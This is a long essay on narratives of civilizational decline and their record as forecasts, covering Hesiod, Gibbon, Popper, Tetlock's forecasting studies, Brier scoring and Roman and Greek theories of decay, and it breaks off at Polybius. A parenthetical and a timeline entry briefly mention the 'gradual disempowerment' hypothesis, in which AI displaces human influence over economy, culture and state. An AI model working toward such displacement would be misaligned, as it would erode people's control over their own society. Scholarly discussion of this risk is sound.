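# Narratives of civilizational decline and their record as forecasts

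## What a decline narrative claims

A decline narrative is an account in which a society was once better, is getting worse, and is heading for a stated outcome. The form dates from around 700 BC, when the Greek poet Hesiod described a descent from a golden race of men to his unhappy contemporaries. Later authors told similar stories about the Roman Republic, the medieval Church, seventeenth-century Spain, the Ottoman Empire and, more recently, the United States and "the West". Many of these stories contain predictions, and enough time has passed to compare the older ones with events.

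Declinism is the settled belief that one's own society is in decline. A historian can write a decline narrative without being a declinist. Edward Gibbon's *History of the Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire* (1776–1788) is probably the most famous such narrative in English, but it covers an empire that had ended centuries before. Gibbon did not expect the Europe of the 1780s to decline as Rome had.

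### The four parts

In 1616 an English clergyman, Godfrey Goodman, published *The Fall of Man*. Historian Peter Burke's (1976) survey of European ideas of decline between 1400 and 1800 uses the book to illustrate the belief that the universe itself was wearing out. Goodman's book has all four parts of a decline narrative. The high point is the Creation. The direction is downward, as Goodman claims that the earth has grown barren, the seas hold fewer fish, and even the moon has spots. The cause is the old age of the world, which decays as a body does. The outcome is the return of Christ, which the decay of nature "seems to hasten".

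Some of Goodman's observations were sound. Galileo had recently discovered the spots on the moon, and English prices were rising, which Goodman took as a sign that goods were running short. Burke adds that modern historians attribute the rise to growing demand. An author can thus get the facts right but the cause wrong, and the prediction usually depends on the cause.

The high point deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. Decline implies a comparison with some norm, as the historian Randolph Starn noted in *Meaning-Levels in the Theme of Historical Decline* (1975), and somebody has to choose the norm. Burke found that the more radical religious reformers were, the earlier they thought the Church had begun to go wrong. Luther and the Anabaptists were reading much the same history, but Luther dated the trouble to the time of Pope Gregory the Great, around the year 600. The Anabaptists,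 who wanted a far more thorough break with Rome, dated it to the conversion of the emperor Constantine, nearly three centuries earlier.

Starn points out that a decline may run in a straight line towards an end or be one phase of a cycle or a spiral. The writers in Burke's survey drew a related distinction between universal decline, which nobody could reverse, and the local decline of a church or a country's agriculture, which a revival might follow. That is why the same writers could call decay natural and still advise their kings on how to stop it.

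Burke sorts the causes of decline into divine (God punishes a sinful empire), natural (the stars are unfavourable) and human (its people grow soft, lose their liberty or pay too much tax). Whether an author thinks anything can be done tends to depend on the cause they choose. In *Why we fell*, the sociologists Lachmann and Rose-Greenland (2015) compared three Roman texts with the work of ten modern authors on American decline. The Romans generally blamed morals and thought the decline inevitable. The modern authors who combined moral and structural causes thought decline reversible, while those who gave only structural causes, such as the workings of the world economy, thought it irreversible. The modern sample is small, and Lachmann and Rose-Greenland acknowledge that choosing mostly academics tilts it towards structural, and therefore gloomier, accounts.

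The outcome is often the vaguest of the four parts. Goodman named one, and other authors predict conquest, the loss of liberty, or the passing of empire to another people. Many give only a warning, without saying what will happen.

### What declines

The early modern writers Burke studied saw decline in six areas: the cosmos, morals, the Church, political power, culture and the economy. Fear for the cosmos faded in the eighteenth century, while writing about economic decline, sparse before 1600, grew frequent and detailed. For modern narratives, five categories are enough: morals, culture, living standards, the power of the state, and people's control over their own society.

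The last two are easy to confuse, and Rome shows why they should stay separate. The Florentine historian Leonardo Bruni, writing in the fifteenth century, dated the decline of the Roman Empire from the moment when Rome "lost her liberty" and became subject to emperors. Yet the empire went on conquering territory for more than a century after that. Measured by the power of the state, Rome was still rising; measured by its citizens' say in their own government, it had already fallen. (A recent argument about artificial intelligence, the hypothesis of gradual disempowerment, is of Bruni's kind: people would lose influence over economy, culture and state step by step as AI replaces them, possibly while output grows.)

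Authors have seldom kept the five separate, because many thought that one caused another. The most common chain runs from wealth to luxury, from luxury to softness, and from softness to defeat by poorer and hardier neighbours. The Italian political writer Giovanni Botero held that opulence had ruined kingdoms that frugality had raised. John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, applied the same reasoning to religion, arguing that piety makes people industrious and thrifty, thrift makes them rich, and riches make them proud. On this view, rising living standards are not evidence against decline, because they cause it. David Hume rejected one link in the chain, the claim that luxury necessarily destroys liberty. That claim is causal, so an author who relies on it needs to give evidence for it.

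### Absolute decline, relative decline and collapse

The political scientist Joseph Nye spent much of his career objecting to loose talk of American decline. In a 2011 column for The Korea Times, he distinguished absolute decline, in which a state decays or loses the ability to use its own resources effectively, from relative decline, in which other states gain resources or use theirs better. A state can decline in one sense but not the other. Nye's standard example is the seventeenth-century Netherlands, which fell behind Britain at sea while, according to *The myth of American decline*, its economy, society and art "remained strong".

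Relative decline also depends heavily on the starting year. By Nye's figures, the United States produced nearly half of the world's output in 1945, when war had wrecked its competitors. By 1970 its share had returned to the prewar level of about a quarter, roughly where it is today. President Nixon and others interpreted this drop as decline, but a series starting in 1938 shows hardly any drop.

The archaeologist Joseph Tainter distinguishes collapse from decline in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988). He says a society has collapsed when it shows "a rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". Rapid means within a few decades. Established means that the society had been at that level, or developing towards it, for more than one or two generations, so the break-up of Charlemagne's short-lived empire does not count. The signs include weaker central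 control, less specialised work, less trade and a smaller territory under one government. Tainter calls slower or milder losses "weakness and decline".

That definition doesn't require collapse to be bad, and Steel, Giang and Mintz-Woo object to it for that reason in *What is societal collapse and why does it matter?* They point out that the end of the colonial empires in the mid-twentieth century would qualify as a collapse, though most people would celebrate it. They prefer to define collapse as the loss of a society's collective capacity to meet the basic needs of most of its population. The choice of definition matters for the Maya of the ninth and tenth centuries. Scholars agree that the Maya's divine kings largely disappeared, but disagree about whether Maya society collapsed with them. On the needs-based definition, the answer depends on whether people died of hunger, disease and war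 or mostly moved away. Steel and colleagues are right that loss of complexity and human suffering are different things, but Tainter's political sense is easier to use for checking old predictions, because the fall of a government can usually be dated and hunger often can't. Here, "collapse" will mean the rapid loss of political order and complexity, whether or not it causes harm.

### One sentence, several claims

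The claim "The West is in decline" can test these distinctions. Nirmal Acharya (2026) used it as the title of a column in a Nepalese weekly, published after a summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies. The column describes a relative decline, in which China and the Global South are rising. Good figures support the claim in this sense. According to the US National Security Strategy of late 2025, as quoted by the Irish news site Gript, continental Europe's share of world output fell from 25 percent in 1990 to 14 percent today.

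The same sentence could also mean that people in the West are getting poorer, but the fall in share does not show that. An economy whose share falls from 25 to 14 percent has still grown if world output has grown by more than 79 percent (25 divided by 14 is about 1.79). World output has more than doubled since 1990, even after inflation, so Europe produces more than it did then. Whether a given European household lives better also depends on population, prices and who received the gains, so the claim about living standards needs its own evidence, and the answer may differ between countries.

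Some decline narratives are about power, meaning what a state can make others do. In *After America* (2026), the historian Alfred McCoy argues that President Trump's poor choices in office show an American empire in decline, a claim about one country rather than the West as a whole. Nye argued against such claims in *The Future of American Power* (2010), which held that the United States was not in absolute decline and would probably remain the most powerful state for decades, but a judgement made in 2010 cannot settle an argument about 2026. Nye's newspaper column is more useful here because it cites studies of the years of supposed American hegemony. They found that even then only a fifth of American military threats meant to compel change in other countries succeeded, and that economic sanctions worked in about half of cases. If those figures are right, part of the decline people now perceive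 comes from overestimating how powerful the country used to be.

Finally, a claim of decline may be about values or identity. Mathias Döpfner (2026), in *There's still time to save the West*, complains that the West once thought success better than failure and beauty better than ugliness. The National Security Strategy goes further and warns of Europe's "civilizational erasure". According to Chatham House's *Trump's new national security strategy* (2025), the strategy blames this on unchecked immigration, falling birthrates, censorship and the suppression of political opposition. ECFR's *Why Trump's National Security Strategy is a geoeconomic trap for Europe*, a reply from a European foreign-policy institute, calls several of the strategy's claims misleading, starting with the idea that American support for far-right candidates would help Europe escape such erasure. Output figures can't show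 whether Europe is losing its identity, so a reader can accept the 14 percent figure and still reject the claim of erasure, or worry about values in a country that is growing richer and stronger.

None of these four claims is that the West will collapse. Collapse would require Western states to lose central control and break up within a few decades, and a shrinking share of world output or a change in taste gives little reason to expect that.

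### Those who fear the end and those who welcome it

Authors who agree that a civilization is declining may disagree about whether that is bad. In *The Idea of Decline in Western History*, the American historian Arthur Herman (1997) divides modern pessimists into two groups on this question. Historical pessimists fear the end of their civilization. They see the present as undoing "the achievements of a creative and ordered past", and expect a breakdown unless the system somehow repairs itself. Cultural pessimists think their civilization deserves to end. They see the ordinary course of modern commercial, scientific and democratic society as destructive in itself, and expect that once this society has ruined itself, "something better will replace it".

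Historical and cultural pessimists therefore read the same evidence differently. Rising incomes and longer lives should make a historical pessimist reconsider, but a cultural pessimist can accept every figure and reply that modern civilization's success is itself harmful because prosperity has dulled the individual spirit.

The line between historical and cultural pessimists is not sharp, and the distinction works better for arguments than for people. Arnold Kling, an economist who discusses the book for Econlib, thinks that Herman sometimes strains to put a thinker on one side or the other. Twenty years after the book, Herman called Oswald Spengler, the German author of *The Decline of the West*, a historical pessimist in an interview with the British online magazine spiked. The political theorist Kenneth Minogue, reviewing Herman in *The Appeal of Decline* (1997), uses Spengler as an example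 of cultural pessimism. Kling's own update of the scheme lists Senator Bernie Sanders among the cultural pessimists, who are supposed to be awaiting the demolition of Western culture, although Sanders has spent decades in Congress trying to pass laws.

The journalist Fareed Zakaria, reviewing Herman's *The Idea of Decline in Western History*, described its aim as "to discredit declinism". He quoted its central argument that intellectuals had been predicting the imminent collapse of Western civilization for more than 150 years, while its influence grew faster than in any other period. Publishers Weekly remarked that Herman "neatly sidesteps" whether the West is declining. In the interview, Herman traced nineteenth-century theories of decline to people at the top of society who saw the Industrial Revolution threatening their status. That may well explain why the theories appealed to them, but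 it does not show that the theories were false. The growth of Western influence is evidence against predictions of collapse, but it does not address complaints about morals.

In his survey, Burke agrees that writers on decline inherited a stock of images and formulas, but adds that they also responded to events around them. For example, seventeenth-century Spanish authors wrote about Spain's decline because it was happening.

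### Timeline

- About 700 BC: the ages of man. Hesiod
- Second century BC: the succession of four empires. The Book of Daniel
- First century BC: virtue lost to luxury. Sallust
- Late fourth to early sixth century AD: the failing of Rome. Ammianus Marcellinus, Zosimus
- 1377: the cycle of dynasties. Ibn Khaldun
- 1600: the economic decline of an empire. Martín González de Cellorigo
- 1616: the old age of the world. Godfrey Goodman
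- 1734–1788: the fall of Rome as a historical problem. Montesquieu, Edward Gibbon
- 1853–1895: degeneration and exhaustion. Arthur de Gobineau, Max Nordau, Brooks Adams
- 1918–1961: the life cycle of civilizations. Oswald Spengler, Arnold Toynbee
- 1932–1964: loss of freedom amid comfort. Aldous Huxley, Herbert Marcuse
- 1968–1972: famine and exhausted resources. Paul Ehrlich, Donella Meadows and colleagues
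- 1987: the overstretch of great powers. Paul Kennedy
- 2025: gradual disempowerment. Jan Kulveit and colleagues

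## What separates a prophecy from a forecast that can fail

Writers who predict decline often don't say when it will come or how anyone would recognise it. Nobody can show such a prediction to be wrong, however long the society flourishes. The philosopher Karl Popper thought more careful wording would not solve the problem, because nobody can make reliable unconditional predictions about the long-run course of history.

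### Trends and laws

Popper argued against historicism in *The Poverty of Historicism*, published as articles in 1944 and 1945 and as a book in 1957, and in a 1948 address, "Prediction and Prophecy in the Social Sciences". By historicism he meant the belief that history moves by its own laws towards a fixed end. Marxism was his main example, but he traced the idea back as far as Hesiod. Astronomers can predict eclipses far ahead, so historicists ask why a social scientist should not predict revolutions.

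Popper replied that most scientific predictions are conditional. Water boils if you heat it enough, and a black market develops if goods are scarce, the government controls prices, and nobody punishes offenders. A scientist who wants to make an unconditional prediction must add that the condition holds. A doctor who has diagnosed scarlet fever can predict a rash, because medicine links the disease to the rash and the diagnosis establishes that the patient has the disease.

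Predicting far ahead in this way requires knowing that the conditions will continue to hold. Popper thought this possible only for systems that are "well isolated, stationary, and recurrent", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. Modern society is not such a system, unlike the solar system, which empty space protects from interference.

Popper thought historicists overlook this because they mistake trends for laws. Unlike a law, which holds everywhere and always, a trend is a fact about one stretch of history and lasts only as long as the conditions behind it. Marx, for example, saw a trend towards the accumulation of means of production. In a passage reprinted in Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism*, Popper answered that one should hardly expect this trend to persist in a rapidly shrinking population. Judging how long a trend will last requires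 looking for circumstances that would end it, and Popper complained that historicists could not imagine any. Likewise, an author who finds fifty years of falling church attendance has found a trend, and whether it continues for another fifty depends on why people stopped going.

Popper also argued that nobody can scientifically predict the parts of history that depend on new knowledge, because nobody can know today what scientists will only discover tomorrow. But in a passage quoted by the blogger naimisha_forest in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, he allowed that social scientists may still predict that certain developments will follow under certain conditions.

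The weakest part of Popper's case is the claim that history is a single, unrepeatable process. He was right that watching one caterpillar, however carefully, would not help anyone predict the butterfly, but people can predict it because they have watched many caterpillars. An author who, like Spengler, thinks many civilizations have had similar lives claims to have the same kind of evidence, so the dispute is about whether the cases really are alike. Popper conceded that new tyrannies arise in somewhat repetitive ways. Hudelson, a critic discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, objected in 1980 that Popper had not shown that laws of social development cannot exist, and that Marx had not confused trends with laws in the way Popper supposed. Even if Hudelson is right, anyone who extends a trend into the future still needs to explain what keeps it going.

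Popper used "prophecy" for any unconditional prediction, even of an eclipse. Here it means only an unconditional statement about the long-run future that doesn't specify what observation would refute it. A forecast has a defined outcome and a date, and ideally a probability.

### Is falsifiability a good test?

A claim is falsifiable if it rules out some possible observation, and so could be shown wrong. Popper used falsifiability to separate science from everything else. In *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience* (2025), the philosopher of science John Norton argues that it has never separated the two, because bad theories pass the test too easily. Nineteenth-century flat-earthers drew the Earth as a disc with the North Pole at the centre and a wall of ice around the rim. On that map, the southern tips of Africa and South America are much further apart than on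 a globe, a difference sailors could check. Dowsing is falsifiable too, and in 1986 the German government paid for a test of 500 dowsers. A good theory can also fail the falsifiability test. For most of the history of atomism, its supporters held that atoms were far too small to detect, which made the theory unfalsifiable, but atoms do exist.

Norton would rather ask how strongly the evidence supports a claim than whether the claim can be falsified. He grants that unfalsifiability can be a sign of a problem. A claim may be so remote from experience that no evidence can count for or against it, or its supporters may have protected it with excuses after it failed.

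To test whether a decline narrative's predictions came true, we need predictions that rule something out, but we don't need to decide first whether the narrative is science. Norton is right that a claim deserves no credit for being falsifiable, since a preacher who announces that the world will end next Tuesday has also made a falsifiable claim.

Some forecasts are easier to test than others. Popper held that the more a theory rules out, the easier it is to test and the less probable it is. "The European Union will lose a member some day" rules out almost nothing. "It will lose a member by 2040" rules out every future in which all the members stay until then, and "it will lose three members by 2035" rules out even more. The last prediction is the easiest to refute and the least likely to come true, so an author who makes it needs better evidence.

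Without a deadline, a prediction that our civilization will fall cannot be refuted. In one of Norton's examples, nobody can refute the claim that somewhere there is an electron with the wrong spin, because nobody can check every electron. "Our civilization will fall" has the same form, because it means that the fall will come in some future year, and nobody can check every future year. The claim may well be true, but we can't use it to predict what will happen in the next century.

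A single failed prediction rarely refutes a large theory, as the philosopher Imre Lakatos argued against Popper. In the nineteenth century, astronomers used Newton's theory to work out where an unknown planet should be, and found Neptune there. Lakatos asked what would have happened if they had seen nothing. They would probably have blamed the atmosphere, or an asteroid belt hiding the planet, and kept Newton's theory. A decline narrative deserves some of the same patience, but a long run of failed predictions, each with its own excuse, should lower confidence in it.

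### Five questions for any prediction of decline

1. What outcome does the author predict?
2. By when?
3. How likely does the author think it is?
4. Compared with what baseline?
5. What would count against it?

For *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy checked the accuracy of old forecasts and found that many were too vague to judge. A 1964 forecast of "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988, for example, did not specify how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. By contrast, a 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 can be checked, and was a little high. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) describes a "clairvoyance test" for wording, which a question passes if a clairvoyant could answer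 it without asking what it means.

A forecast needs both a date and a probability. If an event has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, independently of other years, its chance of happening at least once in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. The same risk can therefore be "unlikely" over a year and "likely" over a century. Such words are also unreliable because people can mean different odds by them. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba had a "fair chance" of success. The man who wrote the phrase later said he had meant odds of three to one against.

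A forecaster can be right all the time by predicting only the obvious. Comparing a forecast with a baseline shows how hard the prediction was. Two simple baselines are "nothing will change" and the base rate, which is how often the outcome occurs in a defined group of comparable cases.

The fifth question still matters when a forecast has a date, because a decline narrative also names a cause, and a state can break up on the predicted date for a reason the author never thought of. In *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (2011), the journalist Dan Gardner and the psychologist Philip Tetlock wanted both sides of a policy debate to state beforehand the results they expected and the conditions under which they would say "I was wrong".

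### Scoring "society will decay"

Once a forecast has a probability, anyone can score it. The usual measure is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the squared gap between the probability and what happened, averaged over forecasts:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (fᵢ − xᵢ)²

N is the number of forecasts, fᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to event i, and xᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. A forecaster who gives an event 90 percent scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it doesn't. A forecaster who answers 50 percent to everything always scores 0.25.

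Forecasters gain nothing by exaggerating. Someone who believes an event has probability p but announces f expects a score of p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², where lower is better. The derivative with respect to f is 2(f − p), so the expected score is lowest when f equals p, meaning that the forecaster announces the probability they believe.

Suppose an essayist writes in 2027 that "society will decay". When a reader asks what that means, the essayist predicts three changes in their country by 2037 and gives each a probability. The reader replies with base rates for such changes over ten-year periods in similar countries. The numbers here are invented.

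| Forecast for 2037 | Essayist | Base rate | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy is below its 2027 level | 0.7 | 0.1 | Yes | No |
| The homicide rate is at least 25 percent above its 2027 level | 0.6 | 0.2 | Yes | No |
| Fewer than 30 percent of adults say most people can be trusted | 0.8 | 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Essayist's Brier score | | | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Base-rate Brier score | | | 0.57 | 0.10 |

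Under outcome A, the essayist's squared gaps are 0.09, 0.16 and 0.04, which average about 0.10, and the reader's base rates do badly. Under outcome B, the essayist's squared gaps are 0.49, 0.36 and 0.04, which average about 0.30. That is worse than the score for answering 50 percent each time, even though trust did fall below the threshold. If the essayist thought trust mattered most, they needed to say so in 2027, before the outcome was known. Three forecasts are far too few to tell judgement from luck, especially when one war or recession could affect all three.

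A cultural pessimist might reject the whole table because a decaying society can be safe and long-lived. That is a fair objection to these indicators, but the pessimist then needs to name others. Even forecasts of moral change can be tested. *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* forecast the popularity of opinions on 102 issues in a large American survey, using a benchmark and a test of success chosen before the 2020 data came out.

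### When the condition is not met

Most warnings are conditional forecasts, which say what will happen if something else does. Suppose an essayist writes that if the government cuts police spending by a fifth before 2030, there is an 80 percent chance that the homicide rate will be at least 25 percent higher by 2037. If the government makes the cut, the forecast gets a Brier score like any other. If it doesn't, the forecast is void and counts neither for nor against the essayist. It shouldn't count as a success just because elementary logic usually treats an "if" statement as true when its condition is false. Under that rule, a forecaster could build a perfect record from forecasts whose conditions never arise.

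A void forecast leaves the theory behind it untested. To get round this, the essayist could also give a probability that the government will make the cut, and a probability that homicides will rise without one. Some part of the prediction will then get a score whatever the government does. Alternatively, someone could look at other countries that did cut their police budgets. (If the condition fails because people heeded the essayist, the warning was self-defeating, which is different from being mistaken.)

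A forecast's condition needs to be defined as exactly as its outcome. "If present trends continue" is the worst condition because some trend always changes, so a forecaster whose prediction fails can always say the condition was not met.

### Tetlock's experts

The best-known test of political forecasting is Tetlock's, which ran for about two decades and was reported in his *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He recruited 284 people whose work included commenting or advising on political and economic trends. They typically had a doctorate and averaged twelve years' experience, according to the blogger Jason Collins in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*. Most questions offered three possible futures, such as a government losing power, keeping it or strengthening its position at the next election, and the expert divided the probability among them. Tetlock had 82,361 forecasts by 2003, according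 to Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007) in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*. Gardner and Tetlock put the number at about 28,000, probably because they count the three probabilities for each question as one prediction.

Tetlock scored calibration and discrimination, two components of the Brier score. Forecasters are well calibrated if things they call 10 percent likely happen about 10 percent of the time. They discriminate well if they give high probabilities to what happens and low ones to what doesn't. A forecaster who always states the base rate can have perfect calibration and no discrimination.

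He compared the experts with a "dart-throwing chimp", which gives each of the three futures a probability of one third, and with simple rules that extrapolate the recent past. The experts barely beat the chimp and lost to the better extrapolation rules. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a blog post on the book, gives the figures on a combined scale where the average expert scores 0 and higher is better. The chimp scored −0.01, cautious extrapolation 0.035, and the best statistical models 0.07. The statistical models explained 47 percent of the variation in outcomes, while even the best human forecasters struggled to explain more than 20 percent.

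Over a few years, assuming that a trend would continue did better than most experts' theories about what would happen instead. This is consistent with Popper, who distinguished trends from laws but never denied that trends have practical uses.

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks the comparison with the chimp was too harsh, because Tetlock asked hard questions and offered only sensible answers. The experts had no chance to show they knew a million percent growth was impossible. Berkeley undergraduates, who stood in for the uninformed public, did far worse than the experts. Caplan's point does not explain why the experts also did worse than extrapolation.

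Education, experience and access to classified information made no significant difference to accuracy, and famous experts did slightly worse than obscure ones. Style of thinking mattered most. Tetlock borrowed terms from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, calling experts who explained everything with one big idea "hedgehogs" and those who drew on many ideas and doubted all of them "foxes". Foxes scored 0.015 and hedgehogs −0.025, which was worse than random guessing. Hedgehogs did even worse within their own subjects than outside them. When events surprised the experts, foxes revised their beliefs by about 59 percent as much as probability theory required, and hedgehogs by 19 percent.

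Grand narratives of decline are typical of hedgehogs, who apply one cause to everything. Some hedgehogs in the study argued that the questions covered too short a time and that irreversible trends would eventually prove them right. But as Collins notes, the hedgehogs believed in conflicting trends, so only a few of them could be right. Their average forecast was still about as accurate as the foxes', because their errors cancelled out. Readers may therefore do reasonably well by consulting several theorists of decline and progress with opposite views, but they take a large risk if they trust only one.

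### What later research changed

From 2011 Tetlock's Good Judgment Project competed in a forecasting tournament funded by IARPA, an American intelligence research agency. The project recruited thousands of volunteers and found some, the "superforecasters", who were consistently much better than the rest. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the best forecasters were more intelligent and more open-minded, and they updated their forecasts more. Training in probability and working in teams also helped. Good forecasting is therefore partly a learnable skill, which the 2005 book gave less reason to expect. But most of the questions ran for only one to six months, and about a year before a question closed, only superforecasters still did better than chance at picking the likelier side.

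Open Philanthropy looked up the figures on expert forecasts and found that accuracy fell only modestly on longer-range questions, less than the fall towards chance at about five years that people often cite Tetlock for. On one- and two-year questions, the experts' probabilities were off by roughly 15 percentage points on average, compared with about 16 on longer questions, mostly of three to five years. The share of variation they explained fell from about 16 percent to 13. Five years is still short for predictions about a civilization, which can span decades.

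The 25-year forecasts in Tetlock's files came due in 2022. He had asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, and had also asked the 1997 group which borders would change. Tetlock and colleagues found that specialists on nuclear proliferation had an average Brier score of 0.034 across all periods, against 0.057 for everyone else (lower is better). Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, but low scores were easier to get because the events were rare. Only 5 of the 42 cases changed within 25 years, so someone who answered "no chance" every time would have scored 0.12 on the 25-year questions. The specialists beat that baseline and also the base rate, which nobody could have known in advance. On borders, where 9 of 40 cases changed, specialists (0.097) did no better than non-specialists (0.092), though both groups beat the base rate.

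These results count against Tetlock's earlier statement that nobody can predict anything ten years out beyond the "excruciatingly obvious", but they are weak evidence. Only 15 of the participants were proliferation specialists, they answered quickly, and Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters "a sporting chance". The specialists could also work from a list of countries, some with known weapons programmes, and each question concerned an event that newspapers would report. Few predictions of a civilization's decline are that definite.

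## Golden ages and recurring cycles in ancient and medieval thought

Ancient and medieval writers described decline in two main ways. In one, people fall from a golden age and grow worse over time. In the other, a government or dynasty rises, decays and gives way to another, and the process starts again. Golden-age stories mostly explain why the present is bad, and any prediction is secondary. Theorists of cycles claimed to know what would come next, so their predictions are easier to check.

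### Hesiod's race of iron

In *Works and Days*, a poem of advice to his brother Perses, Hesiod describes five races of people, made by the gods one after another. The golden race lived without toil or old age on land that produced crops on its own. The silver race spent a hundred years as children and died soon after growing up because they could not stop wronging one another. The bronze race loved war and wiped itself out. The fourth race, the heroes who fought at Thebes and Troy, was nobler than the bronze race, so the oldest decline narrative in Greek includes a recovery. Many scholars think Hesiod inserted the heroes into an older story about four metals. The fifth race, Hesiod's own, is the race of iron, which never rests from work and sorrow.

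Hesiod also says that Zeus will destroy the race of iron when babies are born with grey hair. By then children will dishonour their parents, guests will quarrel with hosts, and people will praise wrongdoers and break their oaths. Every generation can find ungrateful children and broken oaths, so they cannot show that the end is near. Grey hair at birth would be unmistakable, but only a few babies with rare genetic conditions have had it. Hesiod's prediction is in effect a conditional forecast, and it cannot be judged right or wrong because its condition has not arisen in 2,700 years.

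Hesiod may not have thought the outcome certain. He wishes he had died before the fifth race or been born after it, which suggests he expected something better to follow. Later in the poem he tells his brother Perses that a city with fair judges enjoys peace and good harvests, and that he doubts Zeus will let the unjust win yet. The story of the races seems to be partly a threat meant to make Perses act justly.

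The form also appears outside the West. Hindu texts describe a descent through four ages, or yugas, in which virtue shrinks by a quarter from each age to the next until the world begins again.

### Roman complaints and the empire that outlasted them

Roman authors moved the golden age out of myth and into their own history. Sallust, a politician turned historian, wrote *The War Against Catiline* around 42 BC about a nobleman who had plotted to seize power in 63 BC. He traced the crisis of his day to 146 BC, when Rome destroyed its great rival, Carthage. According to Sallust, men who had borne hardship easily could not cope with leisure and wealth, and they came to want power and then money. He thought the general Sulla, who took Rome by force in the 80s BC, had made matters worse by letting his army live in luxury in Asia, where the soldiers learned to drink and to admire and steal statues.

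Sallust shortened Rome's golden age in his later work. In *The War Against Catiline*, he wrote that the Romans lived in "the greatest harmony" before 146 BC. In his later *Histories*, which survive only in fragments, he admitted that they had quarrelled from the beginning, and he placed the best period between the second and third wars with Carthage, a span of about half a century. Livy, who began his history of Rome in the early 20s BC, dated the arrival of foreign luxury to 187 BC, in the middle of Sallust's best period. Like the religious reformers in Burke's survey, the two historians agreed that there had been a decline but disagreed about when it began.

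In his preface, Livy describes Roman morals as slipping, then sinking, then plunging, until his contemporaries could bear neither their vices nor the cure. He doesn't predict any particular disaster, and he tells readers to look to the past for examples to imitate, which would be pointless if nothing could halt the decline.

Horace's Ode 3.6 comes closer to a forecast. It opens by warning that Romans will suffer for their ancestors' neglect of the gods until they rebuild the temples. But it ends by predicting decline unconditionally. Horace says that his parents' generation was worse than his grandparents', that his own is worse than his parents', and that the next will be worse still. The notes to the poem in *New temples, new morals* suggest that he wrote it soon after 28 BC, when the future emperor Augustus failed in a first attempt at moral legislation.

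Events fit the poem's opening prediction fairly well. Augustus claimed to have restored 82 temples in 28 BC, and several of the troubles Horace describes then eased. Horace complains that the Parthians, Rome's eastern rivals, had twice crushed Roman attacks and were gloating over the spoils. In 20 BC they returned the military standards they had captured. He also blames civil strife for nearly destroying the city, and after Augustus took control Rome had no major civil war for almost a century. But Augustus's command of nearly all the legions explains the peace at least as well as the favour of the gods does.

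The closing prediction fared worse, and Horace seems to have abandoned it. In Ode 4.5, published about ten years later, he praises Augustus for ridding Roman homes of adultery. He was flattering an emperor, so the later poem is poor evidence about Roman marriages. But his reversal within about ten years suggests that he wasn't measuring Roman morals in either poem.

The table compares the dates of these complaints with the later history of the empire, which was largest under the emperor Trajan in AD 117.

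| Author | Date of writing | Years until the empire was largest | Years until the western empire ended (AD 476) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sallust | About 42 BC | 158 | 517 |
| Livy | About 27 BC | 143 | 502 |
| Horace | By 23 BC | 139 | 498 |

The eastern half of the empire lasted until 1453, nearly 1,500 years after Horace's poem. Anyone who read these authors as a warning that Roman power was about to fail would have been badly wrong.

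However, none of the three said that it was. They complained about morals and political order, and Sallust had a strong case on political order, because the Republic was collapsing around him. The dates do weaken the claim that luxury ruins a state. If Romans were already corrupt by 42 BC, their corruption did not stop them from conquering Britain and Dacia (roughly modern Romania). If it eventually brought down the Western Empire, it took five centuries, a delay too long for the claim to be of much use for prediction.

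### Plato's sequence of constitutions

In Book VIII of the *Republic*, written around 375 BC, Plato has Socrates explain how the best possible city would decay. The wise rule at first, but they miscalculate the right times for breeding, and their less capable children take over. These rulers are soldiers who love honour and secretly hoard gold. Their love of money grows until they restrict office to the rich, which divides the city into rich and poor. The poor notice how soft the rich have become, overthrow them and set up a democracy. Democratic citizens come to resent all authority. They choose a champion to protect them from the rich, and he acquires a bodyguard and becomes a tyrant.

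In Plato's account, oligarchy and democracy are each destroyed by an excess of what they value most, which is wealth in an oligarchy and freedom in a democracy. He does not say how long any stage lasts, but he does specify the order of the stages, which can be tested without dates.

In the *Politics*, Aristotle gave exceptions to Plato's sequence of regimes. He objected that democracies turn into oligarchies more often than into one-man rule, and that Plato never says what follows tyranny. He pointed out that tyranny had given way to oligarchy at Chalcis, to democracy at Syracuse and to another tyranny at Sicyon. Athens, Plato's own city, twice moved against his order in his youth, when oligarchs overthrew the democracy in 411 BC and again in 404 BC. Democracy returned within about a year each time, and lasted until Macedonia, a foreign power, ended it in 322 BC.

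Plato can hardly have forgotten this, because one of his relatives led the oligarchs of 404 BC. That supports the view of some scholars that he meant the sequence as a ranking of constitutions and of the characters that go with them. If so, Aristotle was wrong to criticize it as a forecast.

### Polybius's forecast for Rome

Polybius certainly meant to forecast. He was a Greek politician whom the Romans took to Italy as a hostage in 167 BC, and he wrote a history to explain how they came to rule nearly the whole known world in under 53 years. In Book 6, he simplifies the theory he had found in "Plato and certain other philosophers" and turns it into a complete cycle.

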